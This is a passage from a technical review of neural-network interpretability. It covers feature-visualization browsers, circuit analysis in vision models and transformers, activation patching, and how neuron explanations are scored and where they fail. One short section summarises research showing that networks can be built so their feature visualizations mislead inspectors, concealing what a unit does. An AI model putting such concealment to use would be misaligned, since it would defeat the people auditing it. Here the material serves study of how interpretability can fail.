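The most serious gap is that pictures of what activates a unit don't show how the unit affects the network's output. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, measured both selectivity and effect on output for ten units in one layer of CLIP, including units for fire, sailboats and mushrooms. All ten separated their concept from other images almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.999 out of 1. Bocini then switched each unit off, doubled its activation, and averaged the resulting changes in the network's output vector. The average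 change works out at about 9% of the vector's length for the mushroom unit and 37% for a unit that responds to fashion models, although the two were about equally selective. The ten units were hand-picked, and the thesis describes the causal effect of one of them, a unit for Arabic script, as zero in one place and about average in another.

Bocini also asked 110 people to name what they saw in the images. For a unit that responds to Donald Trump, they recognised him in roughly 65% of photographs with added noise, shuffled pieces or adversarial changes, but in none of the DeepDream images, which activated the unit more strongly than the photographs did. Lucid constrains its images more and usually produces more recognisable ones, though they often activate the unit less.

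### Expansion and disappearance

OpenAI planned to add models and techniques within months of the launch. The main addition came in March 2021, when OpenAI added every unit of RN50x4, a version of CLIP. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh and Olah, 2021) credits Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov with moving CLIP to the site. Because CLIP handles text as well as images, its pages also included text feature visualizations, which show text associated with a strong response from the unit.

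One unit in CLIP responded to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another, unit 1330, responded to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Researchers made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank by adding "$$$" to the image. This is closer to a causal test than anything on a unit's Microscope page, although the added text can affect other units too.

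The site had expanded to 13 vision models by late 2023, according to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023). It never covered pure language models. In August 2025, Bocini reported that the original site was unavailable and called this a critical gap for anyone trying to reproduce earlier work. The loss is particularly damaging because Microscope was meant to give units permanent addresses, and papers that relied on those links lost part of their evidence.

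Others have rebuilt parts of Microscope. For each of the 2,560 units in one CLIP layer, Bocini's replacement has a Lucid image and a map of where in the image the unit is active. The accompanying *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* has up to 100 top images for each unit, with their activations recorded in the file names. Akanksha Devkar has published a microscope for InceptionV1 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. A unit's page there, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, has one optimised image and places for ten ImageNet photographs, each with a crop of the region that activated the unit. The page also carries a warning that the pictures are evidence, not definitive labels.

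### Browsers for language models

Microscope's central technique is hard to apply to text because a program can adjust a pixel slightly, but not a word. Baeumel and colleagues instead let the program adjust the input vector freely, even if the result didn't match a real word. They tried this on 924 elements of BERT, a language model from 2018.

The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best real word, but they were unreadable. Their average similarity to the closest word was 0.12, on a scale where "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67 and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For one element in the first layer, the words closest to the optimised vector were "fuscous", "sicilian" and "snails". The experiment tested elements of each layer's output, not the hidden units of its MLP, so it is weak evidence about hidden units, but it does show why browsers for language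 models rely on real text.

In 2023, OpenAI released its own tool for browsing the units of GPT-2, by then an old model. It included written explanations, whereas Microscope's visitors had to interpret the pictures themselves. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Willison, 2023) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4, a much stronger model, to analyse what each unit tracks. The researchers then grouped similar explanations and had GPT-4 name the groups, so readers could look for units by subject.

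Neuronpedia, a public platform that also began in 2023, covers many models and is best known for features from sparse autoencoders. Its main addition is that visitors can enter their own text to see where a feature is active, or strengthen the feature and see how the model's output changes.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, found a cheaper way to produce good descriptions. It generated several candidate descriptions for each unit from the excerpts that activated the unit most, scored them on excerpts it had held back, and trained a smaller model, with 8 billion weights, on the highest-scoring ones. This model wrote better descriptions than GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI. Transluce described the units of Llama 3.1 8B this way, and built an interface that shows which units are active as Llama answers a visitor's prompt.

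The interpretability company Goodfire released a neuron atlas in November 2026 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain how AI agents ran experiments on units to produce the atlas's descriptions. The researchers also traced which earlier units drive a unit and which later ones use its output, and grouped its activations by the role they play. They then tested whether a description could be used to predict when the unit would be active. They report that most units have one main role.

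The *Neuron Persona Library* starts from the opposite end. Microscope's pictures show what activates a unit, while the library shows what happens to a model's answer when someone forces the unit's effect on it. It covers all 442,368 MLP units of Qwen3-8B, with 12,288 in each of 36 layers. Its makers pushed each unit up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". Each push changes the residual stream *h* as follows:

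*h* ← *h* ± α*r* · *w* / ‖*w*‖

Here *w* is the unit's column of W₂, and *r* is the typical length of the stream's vector after that layer. The makers first set the strength α to 1.25. If the reply was incoherent, they tried again at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the highest value that gave a coherent reply.

In 34,220 of the 884,736 resulting replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. When unit 271 of layer 7 was pushed up, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." Visitors can search all such replies or look up any unit by its number.

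Unlike Microscope, this method intervenes on the model, but very forcefully. At the starting strength, the added vector is longer than the stream's typical vector, so it is probably far larger than anything one unit contributes in normal use. The published method also describes no comparison with random directions of the same length, so it is hard to know how many of the strange replies depend on the particular unit and how many would result from any push this strong. Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted the replies, and no person has checked its labels. When the makers reran 580 clear cases with the prompts grouped differently for processing, 536 gave the same result. They also caution that a unit may act differently on any other question.

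## Can connected units be read as circuits?

The weights between units determine whether a network builds its car unit from its wheel and window units, but a weight on its own is just a number. Olah compares weights to the instructions in a computer program and activations to its variables. A line such as y = x + 5 means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, researchers can interpret a weight once they know what the units at both ends respond to. A large positive weight from a wheel unit to a car unit then means wheels count as evidence for a car.

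The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can learn what a network does by trying them all. The weights are a finite description that covers every input. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but Olah points out that operating systems are also enormous and that engineers can often work them out eventually. Barez and colleagues mention a precedent from the 1990s, when researchers extracted the mechanisms of recurrent networks as finite state automata. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time, and finite state automata are simple machines that move between a fixed set of states according to fixed rules.

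### Three claims about networks

In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions in a layer's activations, and often to single units.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights between them, often with fewer than a dozen features.
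3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann was right about two of them and wrong about how cells form. They called their own claims speculative. The first claim was based on thousands of hours of examining units, but it had known exceptions, such as a unit that responds to both cats and cars. The evidence for the third was anecdotal. Curve detectors had been found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) has since described them in vision transformers.

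If the third claim were false, researchers could still study circuits, but they would have to start again with each important network. The second claim matters more, because without it there would be no circuits to read. It is also falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

### The car detector

Olah and colleagues traced the car detector in mixed4c to three units in the previous layer, mixed4b: the window detector, the wheel detector and unit 491, which responds to car bodies. In a convolutional network, each of these connections is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The car unit's sum at position *p*, before ReLU, is

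*z*(*p*) = *b* + Σ *w*꜀(*d*) *a*꜀(*p* + *d*)

Here *a*꜀ is the activation of earlier unit *c*, *w*꜀(*d*) is its weight at offset *d*, and *b* is the bias. The sum runs over all earlier units and all offsets in the grid. Activity in unit *c* at offset *d* raises the car unit's sum if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

The window unit has positive weights at the top of the grid and negative ones at the bottom. The wheel unit has the opposite arrangement. The car-body unit's weights are mostly positive, especially at the bottom. Some invented numbers, with the grid reduced to two halves, show the effect:

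| Earlier unit | Weight in top half | Weight in bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −1 |
| Car body | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +2 |

Suppose each earlier unit has an activation of 1 wherever its feature appears, and the bias is zero. An upright car has windows in the top half and a body and wheels in the bottom half, which gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. An upside-down car gives −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into zero. A jumble with all three features in both halves gives 3.5, less than the upright car. The weights therefore encode the rough layout of a car as well as its parts.

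The displayed weights are an approximation. Many units in InceptionV1 receive their input through a bottleneck, which compresses the previous layer's channels into a smaller number before the main filter uses them. Olah and colleagues multiplied the bottleneck's weights by the main filter's to get one grid per connection, which ignores the ReLU in between. They also focused on the strongest connections.

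A longer circuit in the same network detects dogs' heads. Over three layers, one chain of units responds to heads facing left and a mirror-image chain to heads facing right. Each chain has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later units respond to a head facing either way. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training hadn't produced something much cruder, such as a unit that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

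### Ten curve detectors

The most thorough study of a circuit examines the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, which respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Generated images, sorted photographs and computer-drawn curves gave consistent evidence of what activates them. When the researchers rotated either drawings or photographs, one unit's response weakened as another's grew, which suggests that the units detect the same feature at different orientations.

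All of this evidence comes from treating the unit as a black box. To explain how the network detects a curve, the researchers followed the weights back towards the pixels. The earliest units respond to edges at particular angles. Later ones combine edges into lines, and lines into small curves in mixed3a. The units in mixed3b combine the lines and small curves.

The connection from an early curve detector to a mixed3b detector with the same orientation is a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The positive ones form an arc, surrounded by weights that are near zero or slightly negative. The later unit is therefore most active when small pieces of curve line up along a larger one. Connections from early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

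These negative weights probably also explain why the early detectors have "echoes", weak responses to curves turned by 180 degrees, and the later ones don't. Suppose each early detector has an activation of 1 for its preferred curve and 0.3 for the opposite one. A later unit that adds one detector's activation and subtracts the opposite detector's gets 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for its own preferred curve and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for the opposite curve. ReLU turns the negative value into zero, so the echo disappears.

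The same weights can explain a curve unit's response to a single photograph. Multiplying each mixed3a unit's activation by its weight gives that unit's contribution to the curve unit's sum. The researchers used this method to discover that many photographs they had sorted as having no curve contained a faint one. They also found that units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature in the next layer use the curve detectors as expected.

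Finally, for *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), they tried to build the detectors themselves. Olah wrote a small network by hand, and Cammarata expanded it. They set its roughly 50,000 weights from their understanding of the algorithm instead of copying the trained ones. This was feasible because the circuit for one orientation is roughly a rotated copy of the circuit for another, a symmetry that reduces the amount to understand about fiftyfold.

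The hand-written units' activations approximate those of the trained units on drawn curves, across a range of radii and orientations. The hand-written units work less well when colours and textures vary. The match is good evidence that the researchers found a working algorithm for detecting curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses a similar one comes from the traced weights. But similar activations on drawings don't show how much of InceptionV1's accuracy on photographs the hand-written units would restore if they replaced the trained ones. *Image Model Interpretability*, a list of open problems, still includes the questions of how well people can hand-code curve detectors and how much performance this can achieve.

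### A feature nobody had predicted

Curve detectors are an obvious feature for a vision system to have, and biologists had already found them in animals. This raises the worry that researchers may only understand the features they expect to find. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* addresses it with fifteen units in mixed3a, each of which responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and a smooth area on the other, in a particular orientation.

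A systematic survey of InceptionV1's early layers turned up these units, which nobody had predicted. They make sense in hindsight because, when a photograph's background is out of focus, the edge of an object separates a detailed area from a blurred one. Later units combine this cue with others to detect boundaries. The tests used on the curve detectors also work on these units, with suitable drawings in place of curves.

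This is a good answer to the suspicion that researchers see only what they expect, but it doesn't rule out features that nobody could describe even after finding them. High-low frequency detectors are also in an early layer, only a few steps from the pixels, where circuits are easiest to trace.

### Induction heads

Transformers are harder to read in this way. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a unit can receive input from any earlier layer, not just the previous one. The routes by which attention layers move information between tokens also depend on the text. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For the token at position *i*, a head gives every token *j* up to that point a score:

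*s*ᵢⱼ = (*Q* *h*ᵢ) · (*K* *h*ⱼ)

where *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ are the tokens' vectors and *Q* and *K* are learned matrices. The head converts the scores into positive weights *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to 1, then adds the following to the stream at position *i*:

Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *O* *V* *h*ⱼ

*Q* and *K* thus determine where information comes from, and the matrices *O* and *V* determine what the head copies.

The best-known circuit of this kind completes repeated sequences. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the model predicts B the next time A appears. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later says "Marie" again, and treat each word as one token. The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

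1. The earlier head gives most weight to the token just before the current one and copies information about it. The vector for "Curie" now also contains the information that "Marie" came before it.
2. At the second "Marie", the later head's scores are highest for tokens that came after a "Marie", so it gives most weight to "Curie". It then copies "Curie" into the stream at the current position, which makes that word a more likely prediction.

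The later head is called an induction head. The model doesn't need to have learned anything about Marie Curie, and the same circuit can continue a repeated string of random tokens.

In a transformer that has only attention layers, researchers can still read such a circuit from the weights. Olah explains that they can multiply the matrices together and describe the model's operations in terms of input and output tokens, without interpreting anything in between. This doesn't work with MLP layers because they apply nonlinear functions.

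The evidence from larger models is therefore less direct. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, recounts a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and others that gave six lines of evidence that induction heads are the source of in-context learning. In-context learning is the ability to use earlier text to predict what comes next, and one line of evidence was that removing the heads weakened it. However, Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that heads, like units, can respond to several unrelated things.

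### Swapping activations instead of reading weights

Researchers now usually trace circuits in language models by experiment. In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy one part's activation from the first run into the second, and see whether the second run's output changes to match the first's.

To test a suspected induction head, they could use one text that mentions "Marie Curie" and another, otherwise identical, that mentions "Marie Brown". Both end with a second "Marie". Let *m* be the model's score for "Curie" minus its score for "Brown". Suppose *m* is 4 for the first text and −4 for the second. The researchers then run the second text again, but with the head's output from the first. If *m* rises to 2, the head has restored this share of the difference:

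(*m*_patched − *m*_second) / (*m*_first − *m*_second) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%

Repeating the swap for every head and MLP layer gives a map of where the relevant information travels.

Swapping has advantages over setting an activation to zero, because zero may never occur in normal use and the model's response to it can be misleading. *Causal scrubbing*, an appendix to the work by Chan and colleagues, gives the example of a model with three modules that normally uses the first two. Because its training randomly switched modules off, it uses the third as a backup whenever the second outputs zero. Zeroing the second module therefore does little harm and makes it look unimportant. Replacing its activation with one from a different input supplies wrong information without triggering the backup, so performance falls.

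Patching mainly shows which parts of a network matter and reveals less about what their activations represent. Chan and colleagues designed causal scrubbing to test hypotheses about both. Suppose the hypothesis is that an activation represents only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then its value for an input that starts with 5 should be interchangeable with its value for an input that starts with 8. Their program makes as many such swaps as the hypothesis allows and measures how well the model performs. A large drop in performance counts against the hypothesis, but some wrong hypotheses can pass the test.

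Patching one part at a time is slow, so other researchers have automated the search. *Finding transformer circuits with edge pruning* describes a method that removes connections between parts of a model while trying to preserve its behaviour on a task. On four standard tasks in GPT-2 Small, the circuits that remained matched the full model's behaviour more consistently than those found by earlier methods. The paper also describes applying the method to models with billions of weights.

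Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic developed for language models, use the same calculation as the work on curve detectors. The researchers first train a replacement for the MLP layers, made of sparse features that are easier to interpret than the original units. For a given prompt, they fix the attention weights at the values the model computed. Each active feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its activation times the weight that connects them. A program draws the strongest effects as a graph, from the words of the prompt to the predicted word. Each prompt needs its own graph, and because the graph describes the replacement, researchers still need to check it by intervening on the original model.

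### How much of a network can anyone explain?

The researchers expected to spend a week studying the curve detectors, but it took months. At that rate nobody could explain a whole image classifier by hand, let alone a language model. The researchers argued that the basic function of a group of units is usually clear at a glance, and that they had spent most of their time on details. They also hoped to find motifs, patterns that recur in many circuits, such as rotated copies of one detector or the combination of detectors for left-facing and right-facing heads. Understanding one motif would help explain every circuit that contains it.

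Motifs reduce the work but leave out the many small weights. Even for the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues acknowledged many weaker connections whose role they didn't understand. One way to avoid these is to train a network with few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. The researchers then isolated circuits for simple tasks in which the model chooses between two completions. These circuits are much easier to follow, but it is still hard to train such models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep them interpretable. The researchers are also trying to link sparse models to ordinary ones, so that the sparse model can be used to explain the ordinary one, but those results are preliminary.

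Researchers may also publish the circuits that are easy to read. Curves were a convenient choice because they are simple to draw and only a few layers from the pixels. An automatic method that treats every case alike avoids this kind of selection. Andrade (2025) extracted one circuit for each of an image classifier's output categories by removing connections until performance fell below a threshold. On new images, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, which is 90.9% of the full network's 52.3%. This shows that small parts of the network can account for most of its accuracy on each category. The hand-picked examples remain the better evidence on whether a person could understand such parts.

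### Several circuits for one behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Suppose a model has two induction heads and either is enough to complete "Marie Curie". A circuit with either head alone would reproduce the behaviour, so two research groups could publish different circuits and both have correct measurements.

*Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* discusses three criteria for judging a proposed circuit. A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the full model on the task, minimal if it has no unnecessary parts, and complete if it includes everything the model uses. When either of two heads can do the task alone, a circuit with only one of them is faithful and minimal but incomplete. The circuit with both heads is complete, but it isn't minimal in the simplest sense because either head could be removed. The criteria can therefore conflict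 when a network has backups, and reporting the backup is more informative than choosing one circuit.

The circuit found can also depend on the experiment. In the three-module example, zeroing suggests a circuit without the second module, while swapping suggests one that includes it. *Scrubid identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* makes the same point about patching in general and adds that automated searches do not show whether the evidence supports only one explanation.

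Researchers can describe a calculation as one step or as three, even when they use the same experiment. *Causal scrubbing* allows both descriptions but favors the more specific one, other things being equal. Specific hypotheses are easier to refute because they predict the effects of more swaps. A circuit is therefore most convincing when its description yields detailed predictions about interventions that were not used to find it.

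Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose circuits they already know. A tool called Tracr makes such networks by compiling a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. *Finding transformer circuits with edge pruning* tested its method on compiled networks and recovered their circuits. But these networks are much tidier than trained ones, so a method can pass this test and still pick one of several possible circuits in a real language model.

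## How can an explanation of a unit be tested?

Interpreting a circuit requires knowing what its units respond to. If unit 4b:373 in InceptionV1 detected round objects rather than wheels, its positive weight to the car unit would mean something different. A person or a language model usually produces labels such as "wheel detector" by looking at inputs that strongly activate the unit and naming what they share. Because the label was chosen to fit those inputs, they can't also be the evidence for it.

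Several labels can fit the same inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, but not for pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Precision is the share of label-matching pictures that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating pictures that match the label. IoU is the overlap score from *Network Dissection*, computed here over whole pictures instead of pixels.

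| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A common test is to show people the images that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label describes them. This measures only recall, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score even if the unit responds only to dogs.

Oikarinen and colleagues used the same idea to test 18 scoring methods. They started with correct labels for many units, which mark the inputs that match. They then either removed half of those marks at random or added marks to random inputs until there were twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five methods passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve). Most failures involved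 units that are rarely active. If a unit responds to one image in 1,000, a label that never applies is correct for 99.9% of images, so plain accuracy is almost useless for such units.

### Explain, simulate and score

IoU treats a unit as either on or off, but a good explanation should also predict how active it is. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated a test of this at OpenAI. The procedure, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe in detail, has four steps:

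1. Run the model under study, GPT-2 XL, on a large collection of text and record the unit's activation at each token.
2. Show GPT-4 the excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activations themselves, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give another copy of GPT-4 the explanation and some text, without the true activations, and ask it to predict the activation at each token. This is the simulation.
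4. Calculate the correlation between the simulated and true activations.

If *a*ᵢ is the true activation at token *i* and *s*ᵢ the simulated one, with averages *ā* and *s̄*, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²]

Here is an invented example with two competing explanations:

| | The | dog | chased | the | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
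| Simulated from "animals" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Simulated from "dogs" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 1, and those simulated from "animals" average 2. The products of the paired differences from these averages add up to 2 + 9 + 0 + 2 − 3 = 10. The squared differences add up to 12 for the true activations and 30 for the simulated ones, so the score is 10 / √(12 × 30) ≈ 0.53. The same calculation for "dogs" gives 15 / √(12 × 20) ≈ 0.97.

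Doubling every simulated value wouldn't change either score. Correlation therefore tests whether an explanation predicts the relative strength of the activations, not their actual size. A stricter test, ablation scoring, replaces the unit's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL runs:

score = 1 − *D*(simulated) / *D*(average)

*D* is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their normal values. *D*(average) is the shift caused by fixing the unit at its average activation. A score of 1 means the model behaves exactly as it normally does, and 0 means the explanation works no better than the average. This test takes a lot of computing power, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

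The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 units. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and the average score in layer 10 was 0.147. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's scores improved when the researchers had it propose possible counterexamples and revise its explanation to fit the unit's activations on them. A low score may mean that the explanation is wrong, that the simulator misapplied it, or that the unit has no short description.

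*NeuronScope* (2026) still scores explanations by the correlation between predicted and true activations on held-out text, though the models have changed. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* applied simulation to image networks, using SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, as the simulator. Labels from *Network Dissection* and two later methods performed poorly in this test.

### What a high score can hide

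*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of OpenAI's explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and put them in sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated the unit, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them.

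Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the phrases that should have activated a unit, according to its explanation, didn't. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the phrases that did activate a unit fell outside its explanation. For example, one unit labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The test may be somewhat harsh, because it counted any activation above zero and so gave faint activity the same weight as strong activity. But the explanations tested were among the top 0.6% by OpenAI's score.

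OpenAI's choice of text for scoring helps to explain the difference. Each score came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top excerpts all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The mistake can only show up if at least one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

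Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness. Correlation passed both of their checks on randomly sampled inputs, but when half the sample came from the top activations, it often failed to penalise overly broad labels. They also tested the scores on units with a known function, such as a classifier's output units. Ordinary correlation ranked correct labels above incorrect ones better than any other method, while the top-and-random version was among the worst.

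### Writing new inputs

Random text rarely contains the cases that would expose a bad explanation, so testers can write such cases themselves or have a model write them. Atkinson and Feucht describe SASC, a method in which a language model writes text that fits the explanation. The score is the unit's average activation on this text minus its average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations. In a test on artificial text-scoring functions with known descriptions, SASC recovered 88% of the descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht suspect this figure is inflated, because the method drew its examples from the dataset used to define the functions.

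MAIA, a similar system for image networks, can generate a picture, edit it, measure how the unit's activation changes and revise its hypothesis. To test the label "dogs", it could replace a dog with a cat and leave the background unchanged.

Inputs created to fit a label mainly test precision. If a unit responds to all pets, every picture of a dog will activate it, and the label "dogs" will look correct. Oikarinen and colleagues found that scores based on generated inputs are biased towards labels that are too narrow. Researchers therefore also need to search for inputs that activate the unit but don't fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did.

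### Labels that change with the dataset

A label can fit a unit well on one dataset and fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most activated unit 221 in BERT's final layer. The sentences from each dataset had an obvious common theme, but the theme differed between datasets. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the units in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

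Later researchers have drawn on more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used The Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and checked that each unit's top prompts came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. Requiring only two datasets is a weak check, and writing the label from one dataset and scoring it on another would be more convincing.

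### Can people use the pictures?

If pictures explain a unit, people who see them should be able to predict its activation for new images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw either photographs or feature visualizations that strongly activated a channel, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. With feature visualizations they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, which were intended as a simple baseline, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. Photographs were more informative in most layers, for both experts and lay people. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy with feature visualizations fell to 65%, again lower than with photographs.

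This doesn't test the main argument for feature visualization, which is that it isolates the cause of an activation. Zimmermann and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore covered different parts of a photograph and asked 323 online participants, in more than 12,000 trials, which version would activate the unit more. Feature visualizations helped, but again little more than photographs did.

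In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used a similar task to compare units with directions from a learned dictionary. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, and 392 completed them successfully. Each trial showed nine photographs with high activations, nine with low activations, and two new ones. Participants had to choose the new photograph that shared a visual pattern with the high-activation group.

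The researchers tested 80 units from each of two image classifiers. For each unit, they took its whole layer's activations on the 300 photographs that activated the unit most. They approximated these activations as combinations of ten learned patterns with no negative entries (non-negative matrix factorisation), then used the pattern that was most often the strongest. Sparse autoencoders have a similar aim but are a different method.

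| Experiment | Network | Correct, units | Correct, dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| 2 | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| 3 | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments addressed a flaw in the first. If the high-activation photographs show birds and the low-activation ones show monkeys, a participant can reject a picture of a monkey without noticing any pattern. Colin and colleagues therefore chose low-activation photographs from the same categories as the high-activation ones, or related categories, but found that this only partly solved the problem.

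People did clearly better with dictionary directions than with single units, and the gap grew in deeper layers, but they still did far better than chance with single units. ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16 using dictionary directions, but not using units. The task tests only whether people can recognise what a set of photographs has in common. They did not have to put it into words or predict what the network would do with it.

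### Pictures that mislead

People may also learn to recognise a picture that has little to do with how the unit normally works. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built circuits into networks that made feature visualizations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to the network's behaviour on natural images. This is possible because optimised images differ from photographs, so a network can process the two differently. A developer could use such a circuit to hide what a unit does from anyone who relies on its picture.

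Geirhos and colleagues found a similar problem in unmodified networks, which also process feature visualizations very differently from natural images. They suggest checking for this before trusting a visualization. They also prove that feature visualization can reliably explain only a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. They propose building networks whose structure makes the visualizations more reliable, whereas VITAL is meant to improve the visualizations themselves.

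### Does a clear label mean an important unit?

Researchers at DeepMind deleted units from image classifiers to see which ones mattered. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, report that "cat neurons", which respond to a single class, were no more important than units with confusing responses. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs, the more selective units were less important. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), the full paper, gives a rank correlation of −0.428 between selectivity and importance. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

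A curve detector responds to curves in cars, cups and snakes, so it has low class selectivity even though its function is easy to describe. This may be why the negative correlation came from early layers, where simple features are useful for many classes. The finding is a good reason not to study only units that match a class, but it doesn't show that interpretable units in general are unimportant.

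Overall accuracy can also hide what a unit does. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that deleting single units reduced accuracy on particular classes, and that units were more specialised in this way than randomly rotated directions. The ski-resort experiment in the successor to *Network Dissection* showed the same pattern. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, discuss evidence that gains on other classes can cancel out the loss on one.

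They also pointed out that deleting a unit shows only whether the trained network relies on it, not whether the network needed to learn such a unit. To test this, they added a term to the training objective that discouraged class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need class-selective units, and that these units impaired performance in some cases. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that deleting these units did more damage in the first rounds of training than later.

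For language models, Huang and colleagues tested whether changing a unit has the effect its label implies. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with "2001". If a unit represents the year, copying its activation from this prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from "2024" to "2001". They ran swaps like this for numbers, verbs, times and places, using groups of units with related labels. On most tasks, units chosen using GPT-4's labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Units chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant words had much more effect, but hundreds of them had to be swapped. The researchers found no task where swapping a single unit was enough.

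This is strong evidence against using the labels to decide which units to edit, but weaker evidence against the labels as descriptions of what activates a unit, which is all OpenAI's method set out to explain. A unit could respond reliably to years and still be one of hundreds that do, or affect something other than the model's prediction of the next year.

Researchers now often start from a unit's contribution instead of its label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, calculate how much each unit adds to its layer's output in the direction of that output:

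*e* = *a* × (*w* · *d*)

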